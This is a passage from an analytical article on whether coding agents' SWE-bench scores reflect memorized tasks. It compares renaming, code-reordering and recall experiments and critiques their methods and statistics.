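General familiarity with popular projects seems to be enough for about half the tasks. The 20-point gap between Verified and the newer issues from the same projects suggests that o3 also remembered particular tasks, although the newer issues may be harder to locate in the code.

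In another test, the models saw only the code just before each passage that the fix changed, and had to continue from there. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks. Some of these passages may be short enough to guess, but Liang and colleagues report no results on unfamiliar code that would show how often that happens.

*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) found an even larger gap. From the issue text alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named every file in the fix for 65% of Verified tasks, but for only 12.2% of tasks from five other Python projects. Part of this gap comes from requiring every file. In at least 31% of the tasks from the other projects, the model named one correct file but missed another, which means many of those fixes change several files. If one correct file is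 enough, the figures are 72.8% and 43%.

Chen and colleagues tested recall in more recent models. They revealed each issue piece by piece to a model without access to the repository, and human experts checked the model's output for task details that the prompt hadn't yet contained. For every model, the experts found clear signs of recall in more than 65% of the Verified tasks. In more than 18%, the model recalled parts of the actual patch or tests. The experts didn't run the same check on tasks newer than the models, so some of the file names that seemed recalled may be good guesses, though the text of a patch would be harder to guess.

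### Traces of memory in a run

Renaming can show where an agent got its text. Suppose that the original repository contains the `shipping_fee` function from earlier, with its line `if member or total >= 50:`, in a file called `shop/fees.py`. In the variant, the tester renames the function and its `total` parameter, and updates the calls, the tests and the issue text to match:

```python
def delivery_charge(amount, member):
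    if member or amount >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The issue says that orders of exactly 50 should pay for delivery. An agent that remembers the project might go straight to the edit:

```
sed -i 's/total >= 50/total > 50/' shop/fees.py
```

The variant doesn't contain `total >= 50`, so this command changes nothing and gives no error. The agent may not notice until a test fails. An editing tool that requires an exact match would reject the edit immediately. If the agent instead writes new code that calls `shipping_fee`, Python raises a `NameError` when that code runs.

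An agent that changes `amount >= 50` to `amount > 50` has almost certainly taken the name `amount` from the current repository. This is good evidence that it read the line, but it may also have remembered that the developers replaced `>=` with `>` and applied that repair to the new name.

When an agent uses an old name, the tester also has to check where it came from. The agent may have read it in a changelog or an installed copy of the package, or may have guessed it. An agent could easily guess `shipping_fee` from what the function does, but Django's `_get_FIELD_display` would be hard to guess. An old name is therefore evidence of memory only if it is hard to guess and the agent hadn't seen it earlier in the run. Similarly, a failed edit is evidence of memory only if the text it quotes matches the original line, since agents also make copying mistakes.

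These traces are more likely to appear during the run than in the final patch, because an agent that runs the tests can correct a wrong name before it finishes. Drăgoi traced 32 of the 78 compilation failures to syntax errors and the other 46 to wrong names for newly added code. None came from using an old name for existing code, even though most of the runs were on renamed repositories.

### Disguising a repository at four levels

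*Schrödinger's Code Repository* describes the most thorough attempt to remove the cues that might trigger an agent's memory. Chen and colleagues changed the tasks at four levels:

1. **Issue text.** A language model rewrites the issue, a second model checks that nothing important is missing, and an engineer reviews the result.
2. **Names.** A translator between the agent and the repository replaces the project's own names for files, modules, classes and functions. For example, `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` becomes `Ledger` wherever else it occurs.
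3. **Order.** The software shuffles functions, classes and methods within a file, but keeps a definition ahead of any code that needs it when the file loads.
4. **Code near the bug.** An agent rewrites the code around the future fix in a different form without repairing the bug.

The team applied the last two changes only to files or passages related to the reference patch. It kept a changed repository only if the tests that had passed before still passed and the tests for the bug still failed.

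At the second level, the files on disk keep their original names. The translator changes the names in the output when the agent opens a file, and restores the original names in the commands the agent sends. At the end, the software compares each final file with the original version and submits the difference as the patch. At the third and fourth levels, this difference includes both the shuffled or rewritten code and the agent's repair, but the ordinary tests still work on it.

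This design may hide the traces described above. Chen and colleagues don't explain what happens if the agent types an original name such as `QuerySet` from memory. If the translator passes the name through unchanged, the command would work, because the name still exists on disk. The final patch uses the original names whether or not the agent typed them, so a tester would have to count the original names in the agent's commands before translation. The team doesn't report this count.

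It does report success rates. The agents used mini-SWE agent on all 500 Verified tasks, with three different versions of each task at every level:

| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Issue text | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Names | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Order | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Code near the bug | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
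| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

Changing the names did by far the most harm, with drops of 6.0 to 7.4 points. It also made the agents take 33% to 112% more actions. With all four changes, the two models analysed spent more than 80% of their extra actions finding and examining code rather than editing or testing.

In one Django task, the agent working on the original code searched for a familiar method name in the right directory almost at once and finished in 37 actions. With all four changes applied, it took 217 actions, including a long search through the files, but submitted the same patch. The team presents this case as an illustration, so it may not be typical.

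Chen and colleagues conclude that the agents relied partly on memorized cues. The results fit that explanation, but names also help a reader who has never seen the project.

### The Delft experiment

Drăgoi found no such drop after renaming. The 25 Java tasks came from two projects, Google's client library for cloud storage and Yasson, which converts Java objects to and from JSON. The first variant only replaced names, about 900 per task, with others close in meaning. The second also changed the control flow, and the third reordered the methods as well. Claude Code and Codex each worked on every version ten times.

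The table shows the average change from the original code:

| Agent and variant | Success score | Searches | Lines read | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, renamed | +2.6 points | +1.9% | +7.7% | −3.7% |
| Claude Code, and new control flow | +1.6 points | +6.3% | +5.3% | −1.9% |
| Claude Code, and reordered methods | +2.1 points | +14.6% | +15.7% | +4.7% |
| Codex, renamed | −0.3 points | +4.9% | −0.3% | +5.8% |
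| Codex, and new control flow | +1.3 points | +7.0% | +8.6% | +13.5% |
| Codex, and reordered methods | +0.1 points | +13.5% | +14.3% | +9.9% |

The success score is based on the share of tests that pass, so it is less sensitive than a resolve rate. If a task has 200 tests and only two check the bug, a patch that compiles but fixes nothing can still score 99%. A small change in this score could therefore hide a larger change in the number of bugs fixed.

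Drăgoi interprets the extra searching and reading as evidence that the agents relied less on memorized patterns and more on code they had just read. This is hard to establish because the results in the same thesis vary widely between runs. In ten runs of one task with all the changes applied, Codex used between 1.7 and 19.1 million tokens per run, but every run earned the same score. Its success score typically varied by 10.6 points between runs of the same task, far more than any average change in the table.

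Only one of the 18 comparisons of tool use was statistically significant, a 15.7% increase in lines read by Claude Code (p = 0.048) on the 13 tasks with available records. With 18 comparisons, one such result could easily be chance. Nearly all the changes in searches and lines read are increases, but they are not independent because all three variants are compared with the same original runs. If the agents happened to read little in those runs, all three variants would show an increase.

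Memory also explains the pattern poorly. Judging by the results of Chen and colleagues, renaming should disrupt memory the most, but renaming alone had little effect on searching and reading. The largest increases came after the methods were shuffled. An agent that reads 60 lines around a method will often see related methods nearby, and after the shuffle it may have to look for them elsewhere. It would then read more code even in a project it had never seen.

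Claude Code's higher success score is also weak support. Among runs that compiled, its average score changed by at most 0.16 points. The rest of the gain came from fewer compilation failures, about four to seven per variant compared with ten on the original code.

The experiment also kept the original names in much of each repository. To save time and money, Drăgoi renamed only the files in the reference patch and those up to two steps away from them, so the agents could still have recognized the projects. The thesis doesn't test how well the models remembered these projects.

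### Names as cues for old answers

A more direct test looks for answers that only memory could explain. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the output of short programs. They then changed the inputs so that the programs produced different outputs, and counted how often a model still gave the original output. They left out programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, because a model could easily give the original output by coincidence.

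Suppose a published test calls a function with 7 and gets 4,096. A new test calls it with 8, for which the correct answer is 9,130. A model that answers 4,096 has probably remembered the published result, since that number isn't in the new prompt.

On programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, Llama 4 Maverick gave the old output nine times with the original names, five times when the team replaced them with strings of similar-looking characters, and three times when the replacements were misleading names. The original names seem to have helped the model recall the old answer. However, these counts are small, and another model, DeepSeek V3, never gave an old output on these programs.

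The same experiment shows that loss of memory is only part of the reason renaming lowers accuracy. Here are Llama 4 Maverick's results on LiveCodeBench, where the accuracy is for the original inputs and the old answers are for the new ones:

| Names | Accuracy | Old answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.2% | 9 |
| Similar-looking characters | 56.4% | 5 |
| Misleading | 75.5% | 3 |

The misleading names removed more of the old answers but lowered accuracy much less. If lost memory explained most of the drop in accuracy, we would expect the opposite. More likely, the model had trouble telling the similar-looking names apart. DeepSeek V3's accuracy also fell with those names, from 99.3% to 91.8%, although it had given no old answers to begin with.

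This test can miss some uses of memory, because a model might recall the answer for a familiar input but calculate it for a new one. The test also used models from 2024 and 2025, which answered in one turn without a repository or tools.

### Lost memory or lost information

Readers use names to work out what code is for. When Le and colleagues removed the names from a program for the game Minesweeper, GPT-4o stopped identifying the game and instead described the code line by line. A person might have had the same trouble. `QuerySet` suggests a set of results from a database query, while `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting software, so a developer who had never heard of Django would still find `LedgerSuite` less helpful.

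Li and colleagues altered the same benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, to spread the relevant information over more files, and the average resolve rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of combining information from many files, and report that hints about the repository's structure improved performance. Memory could still explain some of the drop, since the alterations also renamed the file that needed repair.

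The most useful control is to repeat the renaming on tasks the model can't have seen. If lost information is the cause, success should fall there too. Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues created after its release:

| | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success, original | 46.8% | 17.3% |
| Success, all four changes | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| Extra actions | 76% | 8% |
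| Extra input tokens | 255% | 22% |

The unchanged success rate is weaker evidence than it looks. If success on the new tasks had fallen by the same proportion as on Verified, the drop would have been only about 4 points. With 19 successes out of 110 in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points if we treat the groups as independent, so the experiment could easily have missed a 4-point drop.

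The difference in effort is more convincing. If renaming only made the code harder to understand, it should have added a lot of work on the new tasks too. But the new tasks were much harder for this agent, which solved few of them and took more actions on them even with the original code. Renaming may add less work for an agent that already has to explore widely. Chen and colleagues could reduce this problem by comparing old and new tasks with similar success rates on the original code.

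Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but the team ran it only on the 300 Verified tasks that showed the strongest signs of recall in their own test. Running it on the other 200 would show whether the drop is larger where the signs of recall are stronger.

Drăgoi describes a study by de Koning and colleagues that makes a similar comparison for seven models repairing Java programs without an agent's tools. The models' success fell by 4.1% to 16.0% after renaming and restructuring, and the drop correlated strongly with how predictable the original problem was to the model. Predictability is a reasonable sign that the model remembers the problem, but conventional code with helpful names is also predictable, and renaming removes more information from it.

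To separate the effect of lost memory from that of lost information, a tester could compare informative new names with arbitrary ones. `SelectionResult` and `LedgerSuite` both differ from `QuerySet`, but only the first describes what the class does. If both cause the same drop in success, lost memory is the better explanation. If only the arbitrary name causes a drop, the agent probably needed the information in the original name. The Delft study used informative names and found no clear drop, which would fit lost information, but its projects and measure of success were too different from the other study's to compare the results directly.

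Alternatively, the tester could keep the arbitrary names and give the agent a short description of each important class and function. If the success rate returns to its original level, the original names had mainly helped by providing information about the code. The descriptions should not include the old names or quote the project's documentation, since either could help the agent recall the original code.

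### Why guards and double negations are weaker tests of memory

An always-true guard leaves every name and file path unchanged. An agent can go to the file it remembers and run the `sed` command above without looking at the guard, and the edit will succeed because the guarded function still contains `total >= 50`.

A double negation is slightly more likely to expose such an edit. If the agent tries to replace the whole line `if member or total >= 50:`, it finds no match, because the line now reads `if not not (member or total >= 50):`. But an edit that quotes only `total >= 50` still works.

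Of the four changes Chen and colleagues made, rewriting code near the bug is the closest to these alterations, and it had only a small effect on success. The small drops in the main study are therefore weak evidence that its agents didn't rely on memory. Mahmud and colleagues renamed some local variables but kept the original names of files, classes and functions, so an agent that remembered the project could still use most of what it knew.

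A guard has an advantage over a new name because the tester generates it at random for the experiment. An agent that mentions `if 4817 > 212` must have read the condition in the current code. A tester could use both by putting a guard inside a renamed function. If the agent then edits `amount >= 50` without mentioning the guard, the new name shows that it took at least that line from the current file, so its silence about the guard is unlikely to mean that it edited the function entirely from memory.
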